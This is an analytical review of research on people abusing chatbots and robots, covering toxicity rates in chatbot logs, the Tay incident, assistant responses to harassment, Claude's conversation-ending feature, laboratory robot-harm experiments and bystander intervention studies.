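*Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot–User Dialogues* (December 2025) compares two much larger sets of messages. About 8.7 million messages came from SimSimi, a chatbot for anonymous small talk, between 2019 and 2022. About 610,000 came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat's users agreed to let researchers record what they typed in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both sets contain only English messages from a few mostly English-speaking countries.

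The researchers scored nine million messages automatically using Perspective, a Google service that rates a text from 0 to 1 on qualities such as toxicity and profanity. They counted every score of at least 0.7.

| Category | SimSimi | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.02% | 0.83% |
| Profanity | 2.98% | 0.48% |
| Insult | 0.55% | 0.06% |
| Threat | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Identity attack | 0.08% | 0.02% |

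The reported overall rates of harmful speech, 7.72% for SimSimi and 1.39% for WildChat, are sums of overlapping categories. For example, "You are an idiot" can count as both toxicity and an insult. The share of messages with at least one label is therefore between 4.02% (the largest category) and 7.72% for SimSimi, and between 0.83% and 1.39% for WildChat.

SimSimi's rates were still several times higher than WildChat's in every category in the table. *Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot–User Dialogues* attributes the difference to SimSimi's anonymity and playfulness, and to WildChat users knowing that researchers would see their messages. De Angeli and Carpenter had also suspected that people are less abusive when observed. People also use the two services for different purposes. Someone who wants help with a cover letter has less reason to swear than someone trying to make a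 chatbot say something funny, though the same person may well do both at different times.

The time of day seems to matter too. In both datasets, flagged messages were most common between midnight and 6 a.m. In SimSimi, 2.61% of messages were flagged during those hours, compared with 0.87% between 6 and 9 a.m. In WildChat, the figures were 0.45% and 0.14%.

The five figures for each chatbot add up to its overall rate, so they appear to be shares of all messages sent at any hour. The methods section describes them as rates within each period, but such rates would average out to roughly the overall rate, not add up to it. The peak after midnight could therefore mean that people were ruder then or that more of them were chatting. The periods also differ in length, with dawn lasting six hours and night, from 9 p.m. to midnight, only three. SimSimi users produced about as many flagged labels per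 hour before midnight as after it. WildChat's hourly figure still peaked after midnight, though less sharply.

The effect may be real, since tired people have less self-control, and it would be consistent with the late-night attacks on robots. Dividing the number of flagged messages in each period by the total number sent in that period would show whether it is real.

### Who is insulting whom

A toxicity score does not show who a message is aimed at. Someone who pastes a landlord's furious email into ChatGPT and asks for a calm reply may have sent a very toxic message without being rude to anybody. The same may be true of a novelist who asks for a gangster's dialogue. Conversely, "Are you always this useless, or is today special?" is plainly aimed at the chatbot but might get a low score because it contains no swearing.

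Perspective also misclassifies some of what people type to chatbots. Cercas Curry and colleagues tested it on their own examples using the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 100. Perspective scored 74, compared with 55 for a keyword search and 89 for a language model trained on the students' ratings.

The low rate of insults to SimSimi and ChatGPT is weak evidence that people hold back from attacking machines personally, a possibility that *Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot–User Dialogues* raises. Perspective can label a sexual demand as profanity or general toxicity even when the user is addressing the chatbot. The students who rated ConvAbuse could see from the context whom the user was targeting, and they found that the target was nearly always the system.

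Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, studied who starts toxic exchanges with large language models. They used logs from a free website where about 210,000 people had tried various models between April and August 2023. Removing non-English conversations and prompts that seemed automated left 295,000 conversations. They read 500 of the conversations in which OpenAI's moderation software had given at least one message a high toxicity score, and traced what led to the most toxic message in each.

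Users were usually responsible for the toxic content. Many demanded it outright, while others provoked it, including one who told a model to act as a pirate and gave it permission to insult them. Models occasionally produced toxic content after only a hint from the user, and in rare cases without any hint. Toxicity was especially common in role play, which often involved sexual or violent fantasies.

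Most of this is not abuse of the model. For example, the user who asked a pirate for insults would have been their target. Abuse in the ordinary sense appears mainly in a smaller group that Schneider and colleagues call emotional reactions. In every such case they read, the user was upset with the model, commonly because it had refused a request or answered poorly. One user swore at a model over the code it suggested, and another insulted one for not knowing how Spotify stores a certain file.

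These outbursts had an immediate cause, which supports a situational explanation for this kind of abuse. But the researchers read only conversations that software had already flagged. Many other users must have received bad code that summer and quit without complaining, and explaining why a few swore would require comparing the two groups.

The researchers also disagreed with the software in 8% of the conversations they read. For example, it had flagged a programmer who asked "how can I remove these children?", meaning elements nested inside another on a web page.

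The same logs contain a good deal of courtesy. Users said "please" more often in their second message than in their first, and they often ended with thanks. Schneider and colleagues conjecture that people start out typing to a machine and shift toward treating it as a person once it answers like one. That would fit the media equation, but it may instead be that the most brusque users got what they wanted from the first answer and left.

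### Tay

People can also abuse a chatbot by getting it to produce abusive messages. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter and some messaging services. Within a day it was posting racist, antisemitic and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Users had discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to, which led to some of the worst posts. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, apologised and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a weakness in the program.

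The people who manipulated Tay behaved quite differently from users who insult chatbots such as ELIZA in private, although the two are often mentioned together. They worked in public, shared their methods and wanted others to see the result. Tay was more their instrument than their target, and their actions harmed Microsoft and the groups that the posts attacked.

The case is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users abuse chatbots, since a small organised group can send a large number of messages. It is more useful as evidence about design. Jabberwacky also learned from its users, but its operators filtered out most of the obscenities before it could repeat them. By Lee's account, Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

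### How should an assistant answer?

Designers of assistants have to decide how they should respond to harassment. In its 2019 report *I'd blush if I could*, UNESCO criticised companies for giving their assistants female voices and submissive replies. The title is an answer that Apple's Siri used to give to a sexist insult.

Cercas Curry and Rieser tested which replies people found appropriate. They took 109 typical abusive messages from their 600,000 conversations, ranging from questions about the assistant's sexuality to sexual demands. They sent these to Siri, Alexa, Google Home, Microsoft's Cortana, several older chatbots and some experimental ones in the summer of 2018. They also included chatbots designed for sexual conversation, as examples of what not to do. They collected 2,441 replies, sorted them by type and asked 472 online workers how acceptable each would be in a workplace.

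Raters scored polite refusal highest, with an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving no answer averaged 0.45, and insulting the user back and flirting tied for last at 0.34. The gaps are modest and ratings varied widely, but every age group rated polite refusal highest. Raters disagreed most about jokes, which people over 45 disliked far more than younger raters did.

The commercial assistants seldom used the best-rated reply, a polite refusal. Cortana gave one 17% of the time and Alexa only 2%. Cleaning up a chatbot's training data did not solve the problem either. One experimental chatbot was trained only on text without abusive words, yet 44% of its replies could pass for flirting. When a user said they loved pornography, it replied, "Please tell me more about that!", which would be innocent in a conversation about most other subjects.

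These ratings show what bystanders consider good manners, which may not be what stops an abuser. The raters knew they were judging a conversation with a machine, and nobody had been rude in earnest. Cercas Curry and Rieser say the real goal should be to stop the abuse, and they describe an attempt by Hyojin Chin and Mun Yong Yi to get closer to it. Chin and Yi compared agents that avoided the abuse, responded with empathy or retaliated, and recorded how users felt, in the hope that guilt might make people stop. But their participants abused the agent because the researchers had told them to, so they had little reason to feel guilty.

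A proper test of how replies affect abuse would vary the replies that real users receive and measure what they type next. CarbonBot responded firmly to abuse without success, but that was a single conversation and can't show that firmness backfires. Withdrawal worked for the tortoise robot Shelly, but a user alone with a chatbot has no friends present who would be disappointed when it withdraws.

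### Claude's ability to end conversations

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a conversation in its consumer apps if a user was persistently harmful or abusive (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). The models were to do this only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user had failed, or when the user asked them to. They were not to do it if the user might be about to hurt themselves or someone else.

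Anthropic's main reason was to reduce the risk of harm to Claude, not to improve users' manners. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status but wanted to take easy precautions in case it did. In tests before the release, Claude Opus 4 had avoided harmful tasks, shown "apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could.

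These tests are weak evidence of suffering, because a model that has learned from human writing might produce distressed language whether or not it felt anything. But if ending a few extreme conversations hardly inconveniences users, even a small chance that the feature prevents suffering could justify it.

Ending a conversation seems to cause users little inconvenience, since they can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there. This also makes the feature a weak punishment, because anyone determined to keep insulting Claude can resume within seconds.

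Claude's ability to end conversations covers more than insults. Anthropic's examples of what Claude avoided were requests for sexual content involving minors and for help with large-scale violence or terrorism. People can make such requests politely, so a count of ended conversations would not be a count of verbal abuse, even if Anthropic published one.

Anthropic has apparently not published figures on how often Claude ends conversations with abusive users. In 2025 the company said only that these conversations were "extreme edge cases" and that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature. More than a year later, Goa (2026) reported in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* that there were still no figures. A reporter for The Decoder tried to trigger the feature soon after its release, but Claude kept chatting (*Claude models can now end conversations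 with abusive users*). A single attempt is weak evidence, though it is consistent with the company's description of the feature as a last resort.

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic went further and changed its usage policy to prohibit "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models (Shanklin, 2026). Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) set 12 November as the new policy's effective date. According to Goa, the policy exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in fiction, and testing or research.

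Sood (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that ending the conversation remains the main way of enforcing the rule, and that the policy does not explicitly mention banning users. By November, Claude could end extreme conversations in the programming tool Claude Code as well as on its website, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*.

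Not everyone accepts the reasoning behind the rule. Goa notes that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, and Pope Leo XIV have both publicly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. Someone who agrees with them could still support the rule because cruelty is bad for the person who practises it, but Anthropic did not give that reason in 2025.

The rule is also much narrower than the definitions researchers use. The students who rated ConvAbuse would have marked a single "you're an idiot" as abusive. Anthropic's policy allows a programmer to swear at Claude over a broken build and prohibits only repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose. Neither ConvAbuse nor the comparison of SimSimi with WildChat followed individual users, so neither can show what share of users break this rule.

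## Laboratory experiments on harming robots

News reports and chat logs record abuse but rarely show what caused it, because the people, the machines and the circumstances vary at once. In a laboratory, researchers can decide who meets which robot and change one feature at a time. But participants who know researchers are watching seldom attack a robot unprompted. Bartneck and Keijsers add that ethics boards may object to experiments that require people to be abusive, and that broken robots are expensive to replace. Researchers have therefore ordered participants to harm robots, offered them a mild way to do it, or asked what they thought of harm done by someone else.

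### Electric shocks

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told people to give a stranger an electric shock for every mistake in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time. The stranger was an actor who received no shocks. Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, repeated the version in which the victim sat in the same room, but replaced the actor with a robot.

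The 20 participants were students and employees of the Technical University of Eindhoven. Each sat at a table with a robot that could show emotions on its face and shake its arms. The researchers told them the robot had a new emotional learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity. Participants had to teach it 20 word combinations and give it a shock after each mistake, raising the voltage by 15 volts each time, even if the robot refused to continue. The robot's movements grew more intense as the voltage rose, and its protests followed Milgram's script with a few changes ("My circuits cannot handle the voltage"). If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to go on, up to three times.

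All 20 participants gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts. In Milgram's version, only 40% of participants went that far, and the average final shock was 315 volts. Participants seemed to feel sorry for the robot but continued when the experimenter prompted them. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing humans, and that the media equation therefore has limits.

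The gap is too large to be chance. Even with 20 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such people who would give the full 450 volts starts at about 83%. But the figure for shocking a human came from Milgram's experiments, run in another country four decades earlier. Many educated people had heard of those experiments by 2005, and a participant who recognised the procedure might have given a human actor 450 volts too.

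Mel Slater's team had people shock a virtual character instead. According to a correction in *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008), everyone who could not see the character continued to the maximum shock, as did 17 of the 23 participants who could see it. The other six refused to continue, even though they knew the character was not real. This makes it harder to argue that the participants in Eindhoven continued only because they knew a machine couldn't suffer.

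Milgram designed his procedure to study obedience, and the version with a robot probably doesn't measure abuse. The robot's owners asked for the shocks and explained why they were needed, so participants were doing much the same thing as a technician running a stress test. Someone who kicks a delivery robot doesn't have the owner's permission, and usually nobody in authority has told them to do it.

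### A hammer and a crawling robot

Bartneck and Hu also worried that participants might have gone above 450 volts if the console had gone higher, so they asked 25 industrial design students to kill a robot with a hammer.

The robot was a Crawling Microbug, a cheap kit that moves toward light. For 14 students, the researchers set both of its light sensors to high sensitivity, which made it look smart. For the other 11, they turned one sensor down, so the robot veered to one side and looked stupid. They told the students that the experiment was testing genetic algorithms for developing intelligent robots. Each student guided the robot with a torch for three minutes, and then a laptop always reported that the robot had not become intelligent enough. The experimenter handed over the hammer and said the student must kill the robot to stop it passing on its genes. The experimenter repeated the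 order until the robot stopped moving and its lights went out, or until the student refused three times in a row.

All 25 robots were damaged. The students hit the stupid robot about three times as often as the smart one, a barely significant difference (p = .045). The robot's intelligence had no significant effect on how many pieces the robot broke into or on its five-level damage rating.

The number of blows is also hard to interpret. A participant who is reluctant to hurt the robot may tap it gently and need many blows, or may destroy it with one heavy blow to spare it. Bartneck and Hu saw both patterns on video, and they suggest that a single strong stroke could have been a mercy killing. The number of blows did not correlate significantly with the number of pieces the robot broke into. Students may also have been gentler with the smart robot because it looked more expensive.

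The researchers had planned to measure how long each student hesitated, which might have been more informative, but a camera fault left two thirds of the recordings without sound. They describe their results as "more an indication than a solid proof".

Some students objected to what they were doing. One said, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy," and another called it inhumane. Yet almost everyone on the usable recordings giggled or laughed, as some of Milgram's participants had done under stress. When the staff of a technology site laughed while destroying a toy dinosaur, Strait and colleagues took the laughter as a sign of missing empathy. The hammer experiment suggests that laughter is poor evidence of what somebody feels while breaking a robot.

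Keijsers and colleagues describe an experiment in which people waited longer before harming a simple bug-like robot if they had heard a description that gave it a personality. They also review experiments on switching robots off, which had conflicting results. In one, people hesitated longest when the robot had been both intelligent and agreeable. In another, a robot's plea to stay on caused more hesitation if the robot had shown no social behaviour beforehand. People may pause out of surprise as well as pity, and a plea from a robot that had seemed unsociable is surprising.

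Nobody in Eindhoven successfully refused the orders to hurt a robot, so neither experiment can show whether some people are more inclined than others to hurt robots.

### Power, threat and rude replies

In *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, Merel Keijsers and Christoph Bartneck studied verbal abuse. They had people interact online with a virtual robot and measured how aggressive the replies were. They varied how humanlike the robot was and primed some participants to feel powerful beforehand. In research on humans, people who feel powerful tend to credit others with less capacity to think and feel, which makes mistreating them easier. The researchers expected the same pattern with a robot.

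As predicted, participants who attributed less mind to the robot were more abusive, but priming participants with power did not reduce mind attribution. The less humanlike robot received significantly less abuse from participants primed with power. Being humanlike did not in itself make a robot more or less likely to attract abuse. Mind attribution predicted aggression in every condition except the one where participants met the less humanlike robot without a power prime.

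The participants' beliefs about the robot therefore predicted abuse better than the features its designers had chosen. However, the researchers measured those beliefs rather than assigning them, so the beliefs may not have caused the abuse.

In 2019 the group tried again with a different measure. A small Nao robot looked at photographs of faces and guessed which emotion each showed, making mistakes the researchers had planned. After each guess, the participant gave feedback by setting the robot's energy supply between 0 and 100. At low settings, its lights dimmed and its speech slurred. The data came from 143 people who interacted with an animated Nao online and 74 who interacted with a real one in a laboratory in New Zealand.

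The researchers varied power by making some participants "teachers", who decided which answers were correct, and others "assistants", who had to accept the answers they were given. They varied threat by showing half of the participants an extra 20 seconds of video about robots taking jobs and the dangers of unrestricted AI. They predicted that powerful, unthreatened people would punish the robot least and powerless, threatened people would punish it most. They also expected people to be kinder to the real robot, and to a robot they thought had more of a mind.

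The teachers felt more powerful than the assistants but again attributed no less mind to the robot. The warning video did not make people report feeling more threatened by robots, but it did change how they treated this one. Assistants who attributed more mind to the robot punished it less if they had not seen the video, but more if they had. Among teachers, mind attribution made little difference to punishment, at least after the video.

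The researchers suggest that a clever robot seems more dangerous to people who have just heard that robots may take over. That is plausible, but it fits poorly with the finding that the video did not increase reported threat. One or two of the effects could also easily be due to chance. The researchers began with a model that allowed all four factors to interact, dropped the terms that were not significant, and interpreted the rest. This model allowed many possible combinations of factors, and several of the remaining effects were close to the usual threshold of p = .05.

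Bartneck and Keijsers later cited this experiment as evidence that people punish a physical robot less severely than its virtual copy. That was the general tendency, but the online and laboratory groups also differed in other ways. Nearly all the online participants lived in the United States, and their average age was 40. The laboratory participants were recruited mainly around a university in New Zealand, and those who gave their age averaged about 28.

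A low energy setting is also weak evidence of abuse. The robot had made a mistake, and the participants' task was to give it feedback. A person who set the dial to 20 may just have been judging its mistake strictly. The researchers say that their results can't be directly generalised to abuse, which involves an intention to hurt or humiliate and little or no provocation.

### Telling people that a robot has a mind

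In *Pay Them No Mind*, Keijsers and colleagues tested whether persuading people that robots have minds reduces abuse, this time assigning the belief at random instead of just measuring it.

In the first of their two experiments, 193 people read online about somebody mistreating a robot, for example by insulting it or switching it off against its wishes. Some descriptions presented the robot as a social being with a personality and feelings. Others explained that it only appeared to have them. People condemned the mistreatment slightly more when they had read that the robot had a mind, averaging 3.27 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.96. The robot's reaction also affected people's judgments overall, but the researchers could not establish whether an emotional protest led to more condemnation than an unemotional one.

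The researchers then invited 67 people to spend ten minutes with Vector, a palm-sized robot that drives around by itself and communicates mainly through chirps and animated eyes. Participants again read either that the robot had a mind or that it lacked one. They tried out commands and actions, including unpleasant ones such as calling it a bad robot or shaking it upside down. Afterwards they chose one of four reviews for the laboratory to display beside Vector at an open day. Two were meant to be humiliating, including one that said, "He knows he's just a silly little robot."

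Participants who had read that Vector had a mind condemned mistreating it more, but they were no less likely to choose a humiliating review. Surprisingly, people who condemned mistreatment more strongly were also more likely to choose one, with the odds roughly tripling for each extra point on the five-point condemnation scale.

The association between condemning mistreatment and choosing the second "humiliating" review is weak evidence that sympathy makes people cruel, because participants may have chosen that review out of affection for Vector. It called Vector "not the brightest", but it also called him adorable and said the writer loved him. In a pilot study, the review scored 3.15 on a scale from 1 (very condescending) to 5 (not condescending at all), slightly to the less condescending side of the midpoint. Keijsers and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a review may not reveal an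 intention to humiliate.

The experiment is stronger evidence that moral opinions can change while behaviour stays the same, although 67 people are too few to rule out a modest effect on behaviour.

*What's to bullying a bot?* (Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, 2021), from the same group, examined spontaneous abuse in 283 conversations with Cleverbot, a successor to the chatbot Jabberwacky. Users made more aggressive and sexual remarks when Cleverbot seemed more humanlike. This appears to contradict the finding that people abuse a robot more when they attribute less mind to it, though a chatbot can sound human without persuading anyone that it has feelings. A humanlike reply may also make an insult more rewarding by giving the user something to argue with. Alternatively, the abuse could cause the humanlike replies, because Cleverbot reuses what people have typed and people have a lot to say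 when insulted. The researchers warn that their data can't settle the direction of causation.

### A hundred dollars for a kick

The experiments in Eindhoven and New Zealand used robots that few people meet on the street. Lindsay Ouellette studied aggression toward food delivery robots for her doctoral dissertation at Temple University in Philadelphia. She also belongs to a Temple research team that studies how robots move among pedestrians, according to the university's news site, Temple Now (2026).

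Across four experiments, she compared two motives for violence. In moral violence, the attacker thinks the victim deserves it, for instance because a robot has malfunctioned or got in the way. In instrumental violence, the attacker hurts the victim to gain something else, which in her experiments was $100. She told Billy Penn that she had expected the malfunction to provoke more aggression, but participants were more willing to harm the robot for the money.

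This may have more to do with the $100 than with robots. Many people who would never kick a robot for fun might do it for that much money, particularly if a researcher made the offer and they assumed the robot wouldn't break. They might have kicked a dustbin for much less. A malfunction is also a weak provocation for somebody who isn't in a hurry, and punishing a robot makes moral sense only to people who think it could have behaved better.

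Nobody pays passers-by to kick delivery robots, but people who film their attacks may gain attention, and sometimes income, from the videos. Ouellette's result applies better to them than to someone who kicks a robot when no one is watching. An experiment that offered something like online approval instead of cash would allow a closer comparison.

Ouellette also tested whether humanlike design makes a robot safer, and found that people were about as willing to harm a robot with human features as one without them. Her adviser, the psychologist Donald Hantula, drew this conclusion for Uber Eats robots: "let them be rectangles on wheels". That goes a little beyond the evidence, since eyes may still help pedestrians notice a robot or feel comfortable around it, even if they don't prevent attacks.

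Ouellette's results on dehumanisation are harder to interpret. She used Nick Haslam's model, in which some traits, such as self-control, distinguish people from animals and others, such as warmth, distinguish people from machines. Her new questionnaire, the Humanness Attribution Scale, measured how strongly participants attributed each kind of trait to a robot. At a conference in May 2025, she reported that people were more aggressive toward robots that had been presented in a dehumanised way, but her completed dissertation, from December, concluded that making the robots more humanlike did not reduce aggression.

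Both results could be true. Describing a robot as a mere object might remove what little restraint people feel, while giving it LED eyes might not increase that restraint. A dehumanising description may also lead participants to think the experimenter doesn't mind what happens to the robot.

Two other results help test explanations for attacks on robots in the street. Telling participants that robots were displacing workers did not make them more willing to harm one. This is evidence against the idea that worry about jobs readily turns into violence, although a courier who has just lost shifts to a robot might react differently from somebody reading about it. Ouellette also used the Humanity Inventory questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to dehumanise. If this lasting trait caused robot abuse, the scores should have predicted aggression reliably, but the evidence that they did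 was inconsistent across experiments.

It is unclear how many subjects actually kicked a robot. Billy Penn refers to "subjects who kicked the robots", but the dissertation describes its outcome as willingness to aggress. People who say they would kick a robot for $100 might not do it with a real one in front of them, or might find it easier than they expected.

### The same abuse of a human and a robot

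Asking people to judge abuse lets researchers study violence that no ethics board would allow. It is difficult, however, to show a person and a robot receiving exactly the same treatment. Bartneck and Keijsers solved this with a spoof by the film studio Corridor Digital, in which engineers torment a robot that looks like Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot. The robot was computer-generated and an actor had performed its movements, so the studio also had footage of the same people doing the same things to a man.

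The researchers cut both versions into 16 clips. In the first 14, the engineers insult, taunt or attack the victim, at one point with a gun, and in the last two the victim fights back. Each participant saw only the human version or only the robot version, and rated the behaviour in each clip on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" (1) to "required" (7). The researchers recruited 166 people and excluded those who found the clips unrealistic or had seen them before, which left 127 for the analysis.

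The average rating for abuse was 2.40 when the victim was human and 2.53 when it was a robot, a difference that was not significant. These figures make a gap of more than about a third of a point unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller one. Among all the original participants, including those the researchers later excluded, abuse of the robot was rated slightly more acceptable than abuse of the human, but the difference was still not significant. The excluded participants were less inclined than the others to attribute human qualities to animals and natural phenomena, so leaving them out may have narrowed the gap between the two ratings.

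The human clips received an average rating between "unacceptable" (2) and "frowned upon" (3), which seems surprisingly mild for a series in which somebody shoots at a man, even allowing for the insults and pranks in the other clips. Some participants probably suspected that he was acting. If so, the experiment compared a robot that might be real with a man who was obviously not in danger, and real abuse of a man would have received harsher ratings.

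When the victims fought back, participants rated the man's retaliation clearly higher than the robot's, with averages of 3.74 and 2.99, although the movements were identical. A further analysis suggested that they judged the robot more harshly because its retaliation seemed more abusive. Bartneck and Keijsers offer several possible reasons. People may see robots as they see animals, as deserving protection from cruelty but having no right to autonomy. They may expect a robot to be more rational than an angry man. Films in which robots rise up against their makers may also have influenced them.

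This is a problem for designers who want robots to defend themselves. In the Japanese experiment, children obstructed the robot less often when it acted furious, but adults who saw a robot lash out might side with the children. However, Bartneck and Keijsers tested hitting and kicking, and people may be more tolerant of a robot that only raises its voice.

Their finding that people judge the abuse equally also depends on what people are asked. *Can Robots Be Bullied?*, an online study by Sanoubari, Young and colleagues (2021), found that people associated the mistreatment of robots with bullying less strongly than the mistreatment of people. These results are compatible, because an act can be unacceptable without being bullying.

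### Conduct, intentions and opinions

The word "aggression" covers very different measurements in these experiments, and only some of them recorded what participants did to a robot.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Highest voltage | Conduct under orders |
| Bartneck and Hu | Blows and damage | Conduct under orders |
| *Mindless Robots get Bullied* | Aggressive replies | Conduct toward a virtual robot |
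| The 2019 follow-up | Energy allowed after a mistake | Conduct within a set task |
| Keijsers and colleagues | Condemnation; choice of review | Opinion; mild conduct |
| Ouellette | Willingness to harm a delivery robot | Mainly stated intention |
| Bartneck and Keijsers | Acceptability of filmed abuse | Opinion |

Opinions about mistreating robots are the least useful measure for predicting attacks. Keijsers and colleagues warn that moral ratings may not be a valid guide to bullying, and their participants condemned mistreatment more without behaving any better. Stated intentions are a better guide, but they depend on people being able to foresee what they would do when drunk, annoyed or showing off to friends.

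The experiments that measured conduct have a different weakness, because the researchers supplied the reason for harming the robot. In the Osaka mall, the closest equivalent to an experimenter's urging was encouragement from other children, which was associated with severe abuse. But a friend can't give anyone permission to break a company's robot. The experiments also left out many circumstances that recur in street reports, including alcohol and a robot blocking the way. They therefore show that ordinary people can be induced to harm a robot, but provide much less evidence about why people start.

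Small samples make this even harder. In the New Zealand experiment with free cookies, about 4% to 6% of the people who encountered the robot stole from it or touched it uninvited. At that rate, a sample the size of the one that met Vector would contain about three such people. Even if they were the people who would kick a delivery robot, their behaviour would barely affect the average.

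## How witnesses react

Participants in these experiments usually had only a researcher nearby, but people who mistreat robots in streets and shops often have an audience. Onlookers can restrain the abuse, ignore it or join in. If a stranger's objection can stop someone kicking a robot, the kicker's character alone can't explain the abuse. In the Osaka mall, the other children mostly seem to have made the abuse worse.

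Tan, Vázquez and colleagues wanted to know what would make adults intervene when someone abuses a robot. Their 2018 paper, *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, cites research on bullying between people in which peers intervened in 20 to 25% of episodes.

### A robot knocked over in front of a stranger

At a university in the United States, 48 participants each sat beside a 24-year-old man posing as another participant and Cozmo, a toy robot small enough to pick up with one hand. The man deliberately lost a tapping game against the robot and then did badly in a test on Braille letters. The experimenter had left the room so that her authority would not affect what people did. After his mistakes, the man took out his annoyance on Cozmo. He began with remarks such as "stupid toy", and later lifted the robot, pushed its head down, shook it and knocked it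 over.

For half the participants, Cozmo seemed empathetic, looking happy when someone answered correctly and sad when they didn't. For the other half, it ignored the answers. It responded to the abuse in one of three ways: doing nothing, looking sad and shutting down for 15 seconds, or acting sad and later angry. This made six conditions with eight participants in each.

Of the 48 participants, 45 (94%) set the robot upright, 38 of them in front of the man and the other seven after he had left. Twenty-seven (56%) said something to discourage him, though this could be as mild as asking why he was angry. Nobody told him outright to stop, and one of the firmest remarks was "You probably shouldn't do that."

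The 94% figure overstates how many people were defending Cozmo. Participants most often helped because they felt bad for it, but some also wanted it to work, wanted a tidy table or feared having to pay for repairs. Nineteen of those who righted it said they had not intervened. Carlson (2017) points out that people who see someone abuse a slow photocopier may rarely feel sympathy for it but might still pick up its paper tray. If the man had knocked over a lamp in some sessions, the results would have shown how much of the help was ordinary tidiness.

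Participants' reasons for not intervening were just as mixed. Some saw nothing worth objecting to, and one called the robot, Cozmo, "just a toy". Others thought it wasn't their place to correct a stranger, and one feared "being judged for caring about the robot". A bystander who does nothing may therefore condone the abuse, or may disapprove but be afraid of looking silly.

The robot's empathy had conflicting effects. Seventeen of the 24 people who met the empathetic Cozmo said they had intervened, compared with ten of the 24 who met the indifferent one. But video recordings showed 12 people moving the indifferent robot and only four moving the empathetic one. Tan and colleagues suspect that a robot with no clear role in the task was easier to move out of the way.

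Participants rated the verbal abuse of Cozmo as worse when the robot shut down (6.63 on a seven-point scale) than when it reacted emotionally (5.13) or did nothing (5.06). The shutdown did not appear to make them more likely to step in, though the groups were too small to be sure. Some found Cozmo's angry noises annoying, and the researchers suggest that an angry robot may look able to defend itself. So although an angry response reduced obstruction by Japanese children, it might also make nearby adults less likely to help the robot.

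### Robots that look sad for each other

Marynel Vázquez, who co-wrote that study, later led a group at Yale University that tested whether other robots could prompt people to help. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* describes the experiment, which Joe Connolly and colleagues presented in 2020. Each participant built structures from wooden blocks with a confederate and three Cozmo robots. A yellow Cozmo sometimes made mistakes, and the confederate called it stupid, pushed its head down, shook it and threw it across the table. Each time, the yellow robot looked sad and shut down for ten seconds. Depending on the condition, the other two robots either did nothing or turned toward it and looked sad. When they reacted, the confederate remarked that they "looked sad for him".

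People intervened more often when the other robots looked sad than when they did nothing. The researchers counted both strong interventions, such as physically interrupting the abuse, and weak ones, such as saying "It's OK yellow." IEEE Spectrum does not give the rates, but it lists 13 reasons participants gave for not intervening, and these fit the result. Nine came from participants who saw the other robots do nothing, and four from participants who saw them look sad.

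The robots' expressions may not fully explain the result, because the confederate who carried out the abuse also remarked that the others looked upset, which almost invites someone to object.

The sad robots did not make participants report more empathy for the yellow one or see its treatment as more abusive. The team suggests that people may have felt empathy without noticing it, or may have begun to see the confederate as an outsider in the group. The robots that did nothing may also have discouraged people from helping by making it seem normal to ignore the abuse, in which case the sad ones may not have encouraged anyone. A third condition with only the yellow robot would help separate these effects. Vázquez told the Yale Daily News that the mechanism was unknown.

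Some people at Yale told the confederate to stop, which nobody had done outright in the earlier experiment. Others changed the task to keep the robot from making a mistake that might lead to more abuse. People may have been more direct because throwing a robot is more violent than tipping it over.

Both experiments made helping unusually easy. Cozmo is small, cute and sturdy, while a heavy security robot would be much harder to set upright. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that participants were in no danger from the confederate. Jag Gonzalez could not be sure he was safe when he tried to stop a man kicking a delivery robot in Los Angeles.

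A participant in a laboratory with one other person can't rely on anyone else to intervene, but people on a crowded pavement can each assume that somebody else will. Even in the first experiment, one participant wrote, "I didn't intervene because I felt someone else would be watching."

Unstaged encounters avoid some of these problems, though the provocation is often slight. *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025) analyses how bystanders in public settings describe what a robot is doing. In one French conversation, a man tries to get a robot to stop dancing. One companion objects that it hasn't finished its dance, and another tells him he is disturbing it. They are laughing, and the man is hardly abusing the robot, but joking may make it easier for people to defend a robot if they fear being judged for caring about it.

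### Rudeness that spreads

In a pilot of the Yale experiment, the robot mistakenly destroyed a structure that the participant and the confederate had built. One participant then mildly mistreated a robot after seeing the confederate do it. Vázquez concluded that people may turn against a robot if its mistakes are bad enough, and her team removed that mistake from the final experiment. Either the robot's mistake or the confederate's example could have prompted the participant's behavior.

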